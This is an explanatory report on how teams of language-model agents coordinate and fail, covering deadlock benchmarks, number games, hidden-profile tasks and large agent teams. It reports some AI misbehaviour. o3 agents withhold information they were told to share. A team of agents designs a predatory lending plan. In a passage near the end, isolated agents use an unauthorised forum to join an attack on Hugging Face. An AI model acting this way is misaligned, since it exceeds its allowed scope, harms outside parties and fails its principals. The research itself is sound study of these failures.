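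In the number game, any starting number is a valid choice, so defaulting to the lowest one would turn every timeout into a valid agreement. In a fire, the default might be wrong, so it should be one that emergency services can still change. Early on, this favours sheltering as the default, as long as the system sends residents the order.

The agents also need to know whether the default has taken effect. In Berdoz and colleagues' simulator, every message arrives on time and every agent sees the same votes. On a real network, one agent might receive the deciding vote just before the deadline and begin an evacuation, while another receives it too late and tells residents to stay indoors. Having one component announce the result would prevent this, but the whole group would then depend on that component.

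## Language-model agents that block one another over shared resources

In the number and colour games, groups failed because their agents chose different options, but agents that share equipment can fail because they all follow the same plan. Each takes part of what it needs and then waits for the rest.

### Five philosophers and five forks

The standard illustration is the *dining philosophers problem*, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra first set in 1965 as an exam question about computers competing for tape drives. In Dijkstra's *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes* (1971), five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each philosopher thinks until hungry, then needs both forks beside their plate to eat spaghetti, so neighbours can never eat at the same time.

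Number the philosophers 0 to 4, and give each one's left fork the same number. Philosopher 0 needs forks 0 and 1, philosopher 1 needs forks 1 and 2, and so on round to philosopher 4, who needs forks 4 and 0. Suppose each takes the left fork, then the right one, eats, and puts both down. This works well until they all get hungry at once:

1. Each philosopher sees two free forks and takes the left one.
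2. Each reaches for the right fork, but the neighbour on that side is holding it.
3. Each keeps the left fork and waits. Philosopher 0 is waiting for 1, 1 for 2, 2 for 3, 3 for 4, and 4 for 0.

This is a deadlock, and nobody will ever eat. Putting the forks down doesn't help if everyone does it at the same time, because they will all pick them up again at the same time.

One philosopher who picks up the forks in the opposite order is enough to prevent the deadlock. If philosopher 4 takes the right fork first, philosophers 4 and 0 both reach for fork 0, and only one gets it. Fork 4 stays on the table, and whoever takes it has two forks and can eat.

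The same fix can be stated as a general rule called *resource ordering*, under which each philosopher takes the lower-numbered fork first. That is the left fork for philosophers 0 to 3 and the right fork for philosopher 4. This prevents a circle of waiting, because everyone who holds one fork is waiting for a higher-numbered one, and the numbers can't keep rising all the way round a circle.

Lehmann and Rabin (1981) proved in *On the Advantages of Free Choice* that, under certain natural assumptions, no deterministic program can guarantee that the philosophers avoid deadlock. Roughly, identical philosophers who start in the same position and move at the same time always do the same thing. There aren't enough forks for them all to eat at once, so none of them eats. To avoid this, the philosophers must differ in some way. Random choices can make them differ, since one philosopher may reach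 for the left fork while another reaches for the right.

A philosopher can starve even when there is no deadlock. In Dijkstra's solution, philosophers pick up their forks only when both are free. He pointed out that two philosophers could still starve the one between them by eating at overlapping times, so that at least one of the forks that philosopher needed was always in use.

### Language models at the table

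*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) used copies of a language model as the diners in the dining philosophers problem. At each step an agent could take the left fork, take the right fork, release what it held, or wait. It saw only which forks it held and whether the forks beside it were free. The instructions explained deadlock and asked the agents to avoid it, to maximise the group's meals and to share them fairly. Each run lasted up to 30 steps.

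The table gives results from the revised version of the paper, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Five agents | Runs per condition | Deadlock when all act at once | Deadlock when acting in turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% (11–47%) | 0% (0–16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% (34–74%) | 60% (39–78%) |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% (48–86%) | 25% (11–47%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 77% (59–88%) | 0% (0–11%) |
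| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% (74–97%) | 0% (0–11%) |
| Random choice | 30 | 13% (5–30%) | 0% (0–11%) |

When all the agents acted at once, every model deadlocked more often than agents choosing at random, although for GPT-5.2 the difference could be chance. Random agents probably deadlocked less because they often waited or put down a fork for no reason. Random choice still isn't a good policy, because random agents averaged 0.30 meals per step, against about 0.45 for GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok. But the average covers only the steps before a run ended, so it overstates how well models did if they ate well and then deadlocked.

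In one run from the first version of the paper, three copies of GPT-5.2 reasoned sensibly and still deadlocked. Each saw two free forks, noted that a consistent order would help, and took the right fork. They seem to have recalled only part of the textbook remedy, which is to number the forks and have everyone pick them up in the same numerical order. Deadlock results if everyone takes the fork on their right first.

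The benchmark ends a run as soon as every philosopher is hungry and holds exactly one fork. Any of them could have released its fork at the next step, so the results show how often groups reach this state but not whether they would have got out of it.

Taking turns helps because later agents can see what earlier ones have done. If four philosophers have each taken their left fork, the fifth can see that its right fork is gone and prevent deadlock by leaving its left fork on the table. When all the philosophers move at once, each sees two free forks. But random agents never deadlocked when taking turns either, so a deadlock rate of 0% is weak evidence of skill. Turn-taking was also slower, with GPT-5.2 managing 0.12 meals per step, compared with 0.45 when all the agents acted at once.

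Claude Opus 4.5 stalled in 12 of its 20 turn-taking runs, largely because it kept choosing to wait. About 36% of its actions were waits, compared with 11% for Gemini, and Hasan and BusiReddyGari counted the resulting stalls as deadlocks. Grok did the same to a lesser degree. Hasan and BusiReddyGari suspect that both models default to waiting under these settings, and that a prompt discouraging it would probably help. They don't think the waiting makes either model a weaker reasoner. Taking a fork harms nobody, so omission bias in the strict sense can't explain the waiting, and agents can evidently fail to act even when no option is bad.

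### What ended the deadlocks

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried several remedies on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with five agents acting at once. They ran the unchanged version and the version with a single round of messages 30 times each, and every other version 20 times.

| Change | Deadlock | Meals per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| Remove the shared goals from the instructions | 100% | 0.00 |
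| Show each agent the last three steps | 85% | 0.15 |
| Show each agent the last five steps | 90% | 0.27 |
| One round of messages | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.53 |
| Tell agents to predict their neighbours' moves | 5% | 0.59 |
| Tell agents to wait sometimes before taking a fork | 0% | 0.28 |
| State an ordering rule | 0% | 0.73 |

With only 20 runs, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate as high as 16%. The differences among the remedies that worked could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between them and the remedies that failed is far too large for chance to explain.

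The shared goals alone did little to prevent deadlock. The deadlock rate was 100% without them and 90% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Every agent had the goal of avoiding deadlock, but had no guidance on whether to reach for a fork or let its neighbour go first.

Messages worked only when agents could answer them before moving. With one round of messages, an agent sent its message along with its action, so by the time its neighbours read "I will take my left fork", the agent had already tried to. With three rounds, agents could see that their plans clashed and change them before anyone touched a fork.

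The first version of the paper, from February 2026, tested only single messages. Deadlock among GPT-5.2 agents rose from 25% to 65% when they could send messages, and the agents did what they had announced only 29% of the time. Hasan and BusiReddyGari concluded that communication did not solve the problem and could make it worse. The later results suggest that this conclusion was too broad, at least for Gemini. The researchers tried the longer discussions only on Gemini, so it is unknown whether three rounds would also reduce deadlock among GPT-5.2 agents.

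Discussion also takes time, which the benchmark doesn't count. Each agent must reply four times to exchange three rounds of messages and then act, but only once under the ordering rule. If every reply takes equally long, agents using the rule eat about five times as many meals in the same time. For agents directing an evacuation, this speed could easily matter more than the small differences in deadlock.

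Under the ordering rule, even-numbered philosophers took the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. This had a serious flaw because when two philosophers grab the same fork, the benchmark gives it to the one with the lower number. Philosophers 0 and 1 both start with fork 1, so philosopher 1 always loses it, and philosopher 3 always loses fork 3 to philosopher 2. Working through the rule by hand gives ten meals to philosopher 2, six each to philosophers 0 and 4, and none to the other two. These counts exactly match the paper's figures for total meals and fairness. A designer could fix this by rotating who wins a contested fork. Without a change like this, a group can pass a test for deadlock even though two of its five members never eat.

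### Why ten agents did better than five

Doubling the group from five to ten agents cut deadlock from 90% to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 77% to 17% for Llama 4 Maverick. Deadlock also fell from 13% to 0% for random agents, which don't coordinate, so the improvement may not reflect better coordination. In the agreement experiments, larger groups often did worse.

The main reason is probably that deadlock requires every philosopher to hold exactly one fork at the same moment. A single exception prevents it, and a larger table has more chances for one.

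A rough calculation suggests that most of the improvement with more agents could have happened without any better coordination. If 90% of 30-step runs end in deadlock, the chance of deadlock at each step is about 7.4%. If each agent gets caught holding one fork independently of the others, doubling the number of agents squares that chance, to about 0.55% per step, or 15% over a whole run. Gemini's actual rate was 10%, with a confidence interval from 4% to 26%. For Llama, the same calculation predicts 7%, below the actual 17%. The calculation is rough because real agents at a table are not independent.

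In the first version of Hasan and BusiReddyGari's paper, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 95% of runs with three philosophers at the table. They later dropped the three-philosopher condition because random agents also deadlocked about 60% of the time.

The finding is therefore no reason to add agents to an emergency system. A table of ten philosophers avoids deadlock if one of them eats, even if the other nine get nothing, but an evacuation that needs all ten agents fails if only one does its job.

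### Do newer models still get stuck?

Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, tested later models 30 times each with five agents at the table. The agents took turns in a freshly shuffled order for five rounds. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 each deadlocked in 10% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53%.

So taking turns does not reliably prevent deadlock. The set-up had changed, so these figures don't show that GPT-5.4 is worse than GPT-5.2, which never deadlocked when agents took turns. The new instructions told each agent to eat as many meals as possible, without asking it to maximise the group's meals or share them fairly. The runs were also so short that each philosopher could eat at most once, since a meal takes three turns. Claude Opus 4.7's groups averaged 2.6 meals out of a possible five.

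Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 17% of runs but never ate a meal. It still scored 0.83 on the study's combined measure, almost as much as Grok 4.2, because avoiding deadlock earned a full point whether or not anyone ate. A measure like this rewards agents for never committing to anything. Training another model, Qwen3-14B, on the same score did not reduce deadlock, which occurred in 87% of runs before training and 90% after.

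The effect of group size seems to persist in newer models. GPT-5.4's average score rose from 0.45 with five philosophers to 0.97 with fifteen. The higher score implies a deadlock rate of at most about 14% with fifteen.

### When agents must differ and when they must match

Randomness or a late start can stop dining philosophers from all grabbing forks at once, but they are harmful when agents need to make the same choice. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested both cases with two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B that had ten steps to collect eight balls and could not send messages. A ball counted only if exactly one agent chose it in one version, and only if both did in the other.

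The agents never completed the first version when their answers had no randomness. They reached for the same ball, collided, changed their minds in the same way and collided again. Labelling one "Leader" and the other "Follower" made no difference, because the labels didn't specify which agent should take which ball. More randomness led them to act differently on some steps, but made them worse at the version in which they had to match.

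Even with ideal randomness, two agents that draw from the same set of probabilities will sometimes pick the same ball. The probability that they pick different balls is at most 7/8 when eight balls remain, 5/6 when six remain, 3/4 when four remain and 1/2 when two remain. Their chance of finishing in the minimum four steps is therefore at most about 27%.

Agents coordinated well when a prompt had each one first decide whether a target needed one agent or both, then work out how to divide the labour and take the part that went with its role. Across three settings, agents with this prompt completed 99% of tasks that required them to split up, 100% of those that required them to match, and 99% of those that mixed the two. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, they completed 41%, 97% and 57%. Emergencies usually require both. The agents on the estate, for example, must send residents the same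 instruction, but only one of them should book the buses.

Agents must also share the same division of labour, and models tend to assume too readily that they do. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, used a game in which one agent sees a cat or a dog and can tell its partner only by switching a light on or leaving it off. The agents have not agreed what either signal means. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10, but the first agent can instead reveal the animal for a guaranteed 5. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro used "on" to mean cat, GPT-5.2 read it as dog, and each treated its own reading as the usual one.

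Greater capability has not reliably solved this problem. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 revealed the animal more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol revealed it much less often than GPT-5.2. Telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy cut its use of the safe option from about 75% to 5%.

Hayler and colleagues told agents to avoid any plan that relied on an arbitrary convention. This reduced failures for GPT-5.2 in five of nine games, and for Grok 4.1 Fast in six. But when Yuan and colleagues gave their agents the same instruction, success across all the target-choosing tasks fell from 65% with ordinary reasoning to 53%. Those tasks had no safe option to fall back on, so the agents needed an arbitrary rule to break ties, but under the instruction they rejected every division of labour that could equally well have gone the other way.

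### From forks to emergencies

Suppose one agent is evacuating a school and another a care home. Each needs a coach and a police escort, and only one of each is left. The first agent books the coach, the second books the escort, and each keeps what it has while waiting for what the other holds. Both acted sensibly in reserving something scarce. The rule "always book the escort before the coach" would have prevented the deadlock, because the agent that failed to get the escort would not be holding the coach.

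This kind of waiting is a bigger problem for software agents than for ordinary programs. Programs often claim a file or record with a *lock*, which keeps others out much as holding a fork does. According to *CoAgent* (2026), locks that a database would hold for milliseconds can last minutes while a language model reasons. Agents also tend to read widely, so they lock more things, and deadlocks become routine. The usual alternative is to let every agent proceed and redo any work that conflicts, but this can throw away minutes of reasoning. *Position* (2026) therefore argues for adapting the old methods, for instance by making a model's reasoning interruptible.

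Designers can also look for deadlocks before they occur. *TraceFix* (2026) sets 48 tasks in which a language model must write a protocol from a plain description of the agents, their resources and who can message whom. A program then checks whether the protocol can deadlock. Such a check could detect the deadlock between the coach and the escort, but it could not show that the right people leave first.

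The dining philosophers problem doesn't require that judgement, because all the meals are worth the same and, apart from fairness, it doesn't matter who eats first. But in a fire, a rule fixed in advance might give the last coach to the school even though smoke is about to reach the care home.

The philosophers also don't have to choose between harms. They can put a fork down, lose a little time and try again. An agent that gives up a half-loaded coach may leave people standing in the smoke. A rule requiring agents to let go and retry is therefore much safer for forks than for coaches, and in an emergency it would have to take effect before anyone boards.

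## How teams of software agents differ from human teams

Human teams and software teams are clearest to compare when both do the same task. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) had language-model agents play a number game that groups of people had played for a study published in 2011.

### One game for people and programs

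Each player secretly picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the picks add up to a hidden target. Players can't talk or see one another's picks. After each round, they all learn whether the total was too high or too low, and in half the games they also learn by how much. A group has 15 rounds.

Suppose the target is 76 and three players pick 25, 25 and 20. They learn that the total is 6 too low. If each adds 2, they win, but if each tries to correct the whole error by adding 6, the total rises to 88.

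The people played in 18 groups of 2 to 17, with about ten games per group. The models played in groups of the same sizes with the same targets. The table shows the share of games each solved when the agents reasoned step by step before answering.

| Group size and feedback | People | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2–3 players, direction only | 86% | 100% | 95% | 89% | 95% |
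| 2–3 players, size of error | 98% | 98% | 100% | 77% | 48% |
| 4–7 players, direction only | 48% | 100% | 56% | 56% | 76% |
| 4–7 players, size of error | 64% | 80% | 72% | 12% | 4% |
| 10–17 players, direction only | 35% | 45% | 30% | 10% | 15% |
| 10–17 players, size of error | 50% | 30% | 45% | 0% | 5% |

Maini and colleagues conclude that language models generally did worse than people, but this depends heavily on the model and the feedback. When players learned only the direction of the error, all four models beat people in groups of up to seven. The largest groups of both people and programs did worst. Only four of the human groups had ten or more players, so small differences in the last two rows could easily be due to chance.

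People made much better use of the size of the error than the language models did. In the smallest groups, knowing it cut people's average from 9.3 rounds to 4.3, counting each unsolved game as 15 rounds. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved from 6.7 rounds to 5.0, while Llama 3.3 slowed from 7.2 to 10.3.

People succeeded partly by keeping their numbers the same. When they knew the size of the error, 4% of players in the smallest groups kept the same number for an entire game, as did 12% in the mid-sized groups and 19% in the largest. Each player who does this leaves the others with one fewer person to coordinate with. No agent in any of the model groups kept the same number for an entire game. Agents often began by changing their number in nearly every round, and they still changed it far more often than people did as the total approached the target.

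The models also overreacted. If a total was 20 too low, people raised it by about 15 on average, and models by about 28. The models' average overreaction would not stop a group from winning, since the error would shrink from 20 to about 8 and then 3. Some groups must have swung much more than that. In the games that Gemini's largest groups failed, the final total was off by an average of 147.

Copies of a model tended to move together, sometimes picking identical numbers. Three identical numbers always add up to a multiple of three, so three copies that always pick the same number can't reach 76. Groups of different models varied more but did no better. People improved with practice, needing 0.6 to 0.9 fewer rounds with each new game, while the models improved little or not at all.

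Maini and colleagues tested whether constant switching was part of the problem by training a smaller model, Qwen2.5 14B, to repeat its previous number more often. The original model almost always switched, and the final version almost never did. Versions in between often solved more games than either. This is better evidence than the comparison with people because the researchers deliberately changed the habit and measured the results.

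This tendency to keep changing answers is surprising, since models often prefer inaction in moral dilemmas. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model may associate changing its answer with making progress. If so, agents directing an evacuation could look busy revising their orders while residents still had no settled instruction.

### Agreeing too early

Agents that can read one another's answers may make the opposite mistake of settling too soon. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* looked for both problems in debates on medicine, finance, ethics, computer code and other subjects. In most of the debates, three to seven agents answered alone, then read one another's answers and revised their own, for up to five rounds in total. The agents ran on open models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters.

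The researchers ran 7,300 debates and kept the 3,211 that ended in a wrong answer after more than one round. Of these, 1,913 (60%) showed *premature consensus*, in which agents agree without independently checking the answer. In 834 (26%), the agents repeatedly switched answers or split over them. A debate could have both problems.

Language models did most of the labelling, working from summaries of each debate. Three people also labelled each of 200 failed debates. The automatic labels scored 0.84 against theirs on a measure of overlap where 1 is perfect agreement, so they are reasonably close to the ones people would choose.

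The researchers kept only failures, which leaves out every group that agreed too early and happened to be right, so the 60% figure does not measure how often teams of agents agree too early. When they examined 500 debates that ended correctly, they found premature consensus in 20%, compared with 71% of failed debates on similar material.

Even that comparison probably exaggerates the harm. The instructions for labelling failed debates were written as if something had gone wrong, while those for successful debates did not reveal the outcome. The researchers also had a model label 304 debates, half with right answers and half with wrong answers to the same questions, without telling it the outcomes. It found premature consensus in 134 of them, split almost evenly between right and wrong answers. Much of the gap between 20% and 71% may therefore come from the labelling or from the difficulty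 of the questions.

The debate rules also favoured early agreement over endless discussion. If the agents still disagreed after the last round, a moderator picked an answer, so no group could fail to decide. In the number game where agents had to vote to stop, most failures were timeouts. Which failure is more common in software teams depends at least partly on whether the rules force a decision.

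Larger groups more often overruled members who were right. In groups of three, agents who started out right but in the minority lost the argument in 11% of debates and won it in 8%. In groups of seven, they lost it in 18% and won it in 2.5%. Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) describes a similar result from Emory and Stanford. Teams of agents fell short of their best member even when they knew who the expert was, because they tended to average the expert's opinion with everyone else's. The problem got worse as teams grew.

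The debates included no people, so they can't show that agents agree too early more often than people do. A study would have to give people and agents the same evidence to make that comparison.

### Facts that nobody mentions

Psychologists study this with *hidden-profile* tasks, in which the facts everyone knows favor the wrong option and the facts that would correct the mistake are scattered among the members. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) includes a task in which four village leaders must choose where to evacuate the residents. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels ready, that East Town, through a tunnel, offers shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill.

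Each leader also knows one thing that the others don't:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A fire has blocked the truck.

Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill. A leader who hears only one or two of them will probably still choose West City or East Town. Nobody tells the leaders that they have different information.

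Li and colleagues gave three such tasks to groups of four people and groups of four GPT-4.1 agents. The table shows how often individual members chose correctly.

| | People | GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| After discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| Given every fact at the start | 60.4% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 was better than people at using all the facts but worse at bringing them out in discussion. Discussion closed about 54% of the gap between the first and last rows for people, and about 31% for GPT-4.1. With only three tasks and one model, this comparison is suggestive at best. The conditions also differed, since the people had a 15-minute chat and could earn up to $2, while the agents took turns writing a sentence or two.

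Human groups have the same weakness. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 review that combined hidden-profile studies. Groups spent much more time discussing what everyone already knew than what only one member knew, and they found the right answer less often than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

Li and colleagues then tested 15 models on 65 tasks. Groups averaged 30.1% accuracy after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents given every fact. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1%. These rates apply to situations where the facts all the agents share are misleading, because they had GPT-4.1 write most of the tasks and kept only those it usually got wrong when facts were missing.

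GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 51% in groups of three to 2% in groups of seven. But each extra member held another fact that the group needed, so larger groups also had a harder problem. If each agent had an 80% chance of mentioning its fact, all three would do so 51% of the time and all seven 21% of the time. The actual fall was steeper, but the groups of seven were tested on only five tasks, which were different from those for groups of three.

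The agents had little trouble using a fact once one of them mentioned it. On 18 of the tasks, Li and colleagues made every agent share everything it knew in its first message, and GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 4% to 93%. In a separate test on three tasks, asking agents to share everything they knew raised accuracy only to 47%. More discussion didn't reliably help, as accuracy peaked at 15 rounds and was lower at 20.

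A short procedure worked almost as well as forced disclosure. For two rounds, each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason the leading option might be wrong. Then each agent summarised the evidence and voted. GPT-4.1's score rose from 4% to 80%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 17% to 73%. The gain may be exaggerated, because Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55% on the full set of tasks without any procedure, which makes 17% look unusually low.

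Appointing a dissenter is a riskier remedy. Instructing one agent to argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%.

### When helping costs nothing

In the hidden-profile tasks, agents may have kept quiet because they did not realise that a fact was new to the others. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) ruled out that explanation in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. They split 100 pieces of information among ten copies of a model and provided a public directory showing who held each piece. Each agent always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept a copy. The instructions told every agent to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

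The best strategy is to request everything you need, send whatever others request and submit each task as soon as it is ready. A program that did this completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. The table gives each model's results as a percentage of that total, along with results from two variants in which a program took over either the sending or the requesting.

| Model | Normal game | Program sends whatever agents request | Program makes all the requests |
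| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 89% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 80% | 91% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 92% | 17% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 95% | 19% |
| o3 | 17% | 95% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 14% | 30% |

OpenAI's o3 did almost perfectly when a program sent its information for it, so it could handle the rest of the game. When o3 had to send the information itself, it often withheld it. About 39% of its private notes mentioned withholding or bargaining, and in one it called a piece of information a "great bargaining chip", although the game had no trading. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote such notes.

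Yadav and colleagues attribute the same unwillingness to o3-mini, but this is less convincing because it answered about 95% of requests in the normal game. Its results fell sharply only when the program requested every missing piece from every holder in every round, so it may have struggled with the number of requests.

Stating a shared goal was therefore not enough, even though the agents' interests didn't conflict and they lost nothing by helping. Spelling out the best strategy raised GPT-5 mini's results from 39% to 77%, but o3's only from 17% to 31%. A small bonus for each piece sent raised o3's to 49%. The agents could also see one another's earnings, which may have led them to treat the game as a contest. Hiding the earnings and some other information improved o3's results by 22% but worsened Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%.

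This experiment also had no human players, so it doesn't show that people would have shared more, and colleagues in human organisations sometimes hoard information too. The models all date from 2025 or earlier. The experiment is still strong evidence against relying on a shared goal.

### Where the differences might come from

Several features of software could make its teams stall less than human teams, or for different reasons. The evidence for them is uneven.

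| Mechanism | What researchers have measured | What remains an inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fear of blame | People say that accountability makes them hesitate | Software agents have nothing equivalent |
| Training towards caution | Chatbot training went with a stronger preference for inaction in one family of models | This makes teams of agents stall |
| Near-identical copies | Copies made more similar choices than people in the number game | Similarity explains why agents agree too early |
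| Speed | Large teams finish long projects in hours or days | Faster agents would decide in time in an emergency |
| Complete message logs | Researchers can classify failures and sometimes predict them from the logs | A warning would arrive early enough to prevent harm |
| Built-in coordinator or default | A leader helped agents that shared a budget | The same would help with least-worst choices |

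An agent has no career to lose, but the people who train and deploy it care about their reputations. If they criticise a harmful action more than a harmful refusal, training could teach the agent to behave as though it feared blame. A company might also require human approval for anything irreversible, in which case a person would be the one to hesitate.

A team of AI agents can be less cautious than a single agent. Infobae reports on a study by Anthropic, Claude's developer, and the research programme MATS, which gave agents 12 simulated business and software tasks. In one, a bank wanted more profit from new loans. A single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it considered this predatory, while a team designed a plan aimed at people in low-income areas. Agents with narrow jobs tended to ignore messages about ethics. The gap between single agents and teams was much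 smaller with Claude Opus 4.5 than with two older models, so it depends on the model as well as on the division of labour.

Fast communication helps only if agents share what they know. The liaison officers in the chemical attack exercise were slow, but they passed on nearly everything. GPT-4.1 agents could have told the whole group about the dam in a single turn, but they often failed to do so. Like responders who turned inward during the air crash exercise, they made too little use of what others knew.

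A complete log is an advantage over witnesses' memories, which caused trouble years later in Manchester. A program can also read the log during the discussion. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* used a simple statistical model to predict premature consensus one round ahead from the agents' answers and stated confidence. The model caught 69% of cases, and 60% of its warnings were correct. That might justify an extra check of the evidence after a warning, but not an automatic override. A log is less reliable for explaining why an agent made a choice than for showing what happened, because a model's written reasoning may justify a choice without having caused it.

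Human teams can have coordinators and defaults too, but software can enforce them. At Robb Elementary, the plan put the school district's police chief in command, but he did not act as commander. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested groups in which each agent served a different user, for instance when several people ordered food together. Some orders failed, and preventing agents from ordering until they had read their messages fixed more of these failures than rerunning the task did. A control room can tell its commanders to read their messages, but it usually can't stop them from giving orders until they do.

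A coordinator does not guarantee a good decision. In the debates, adding a supervisor reduced oscillation but did not make the final answers more accurate.

### Teams of a thousand agents

Most of the experiments used small groups and models that are now outdated. Current teams are far larger. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem using general tools, a shared database and several layers of safety controls. According to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, the work took 30 hours. More than 1,000 agents also spent eight days building a working prototype of an operating system.

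A team of dozens of agents had taken eleven days to produce the first such proof, in August 2026. Anthropic reports that people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics beyond a one-line statement of the theorem. The later team was about nine times as fast, but it also had a newer model and different tools, so the extra agents may explain only part of the speedup.

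These projects show that work can continue with large numbers of agents, but they had advantages that a control room lacks. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind the platform for the first proof, says it arranged the work as a tree of statements and tracked which depended on which. The proof had 29,500 intermediate theorems, so agents could work on different ones without agreeing on a single choice. The proof-checking program Lean could check whether each step was valid. If an attempt at a theorem failed, the agents lost time and computing power but could try again.

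Work that divides this easily doesn't even need a coordinator. Anthropic describes an early prototype in which each agent picked the "next most obvious" problem and locked that task so that no other agent would take it. If an agent never holds one lock while waiting for another, the circle of waiting that trapped the dining philosophers can't form. An evacuation can't be divided this way, because it needs the coach and the police escort at the same time.

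Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, sending it a defined request and getting back a defined result, but do worse as long-lived equals with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Paliskara and colleagues tested recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four settings where agents served different users and shared something such as a budget. In all four, the group did worse than a single agent serving everyone, and in some cases agents stalled more as teams grew. Naming a leader and stating clear priorities helped when agents shared a budget.

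Large groups can also act together too readily. According to Infobae, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research analysed an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated communicated through an unauthorised forum. Once agents on the forum had found a way to carry out the attack, more than 90% of the 533 active agents joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would be useful to help with the forum's research.

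None of these teams had to choose between equally harmful, irreversible options before a deadline. The village evacuation comes closest, because in one version the leaders are warned that they have only a short time before the rain resumes. But one destination is safe, and the agents talk for a fixed number of rounds, during which the river doesn't rise. To turn it into a least-worst choice, researchers would have to make every route dangerous and raise the water with each message.
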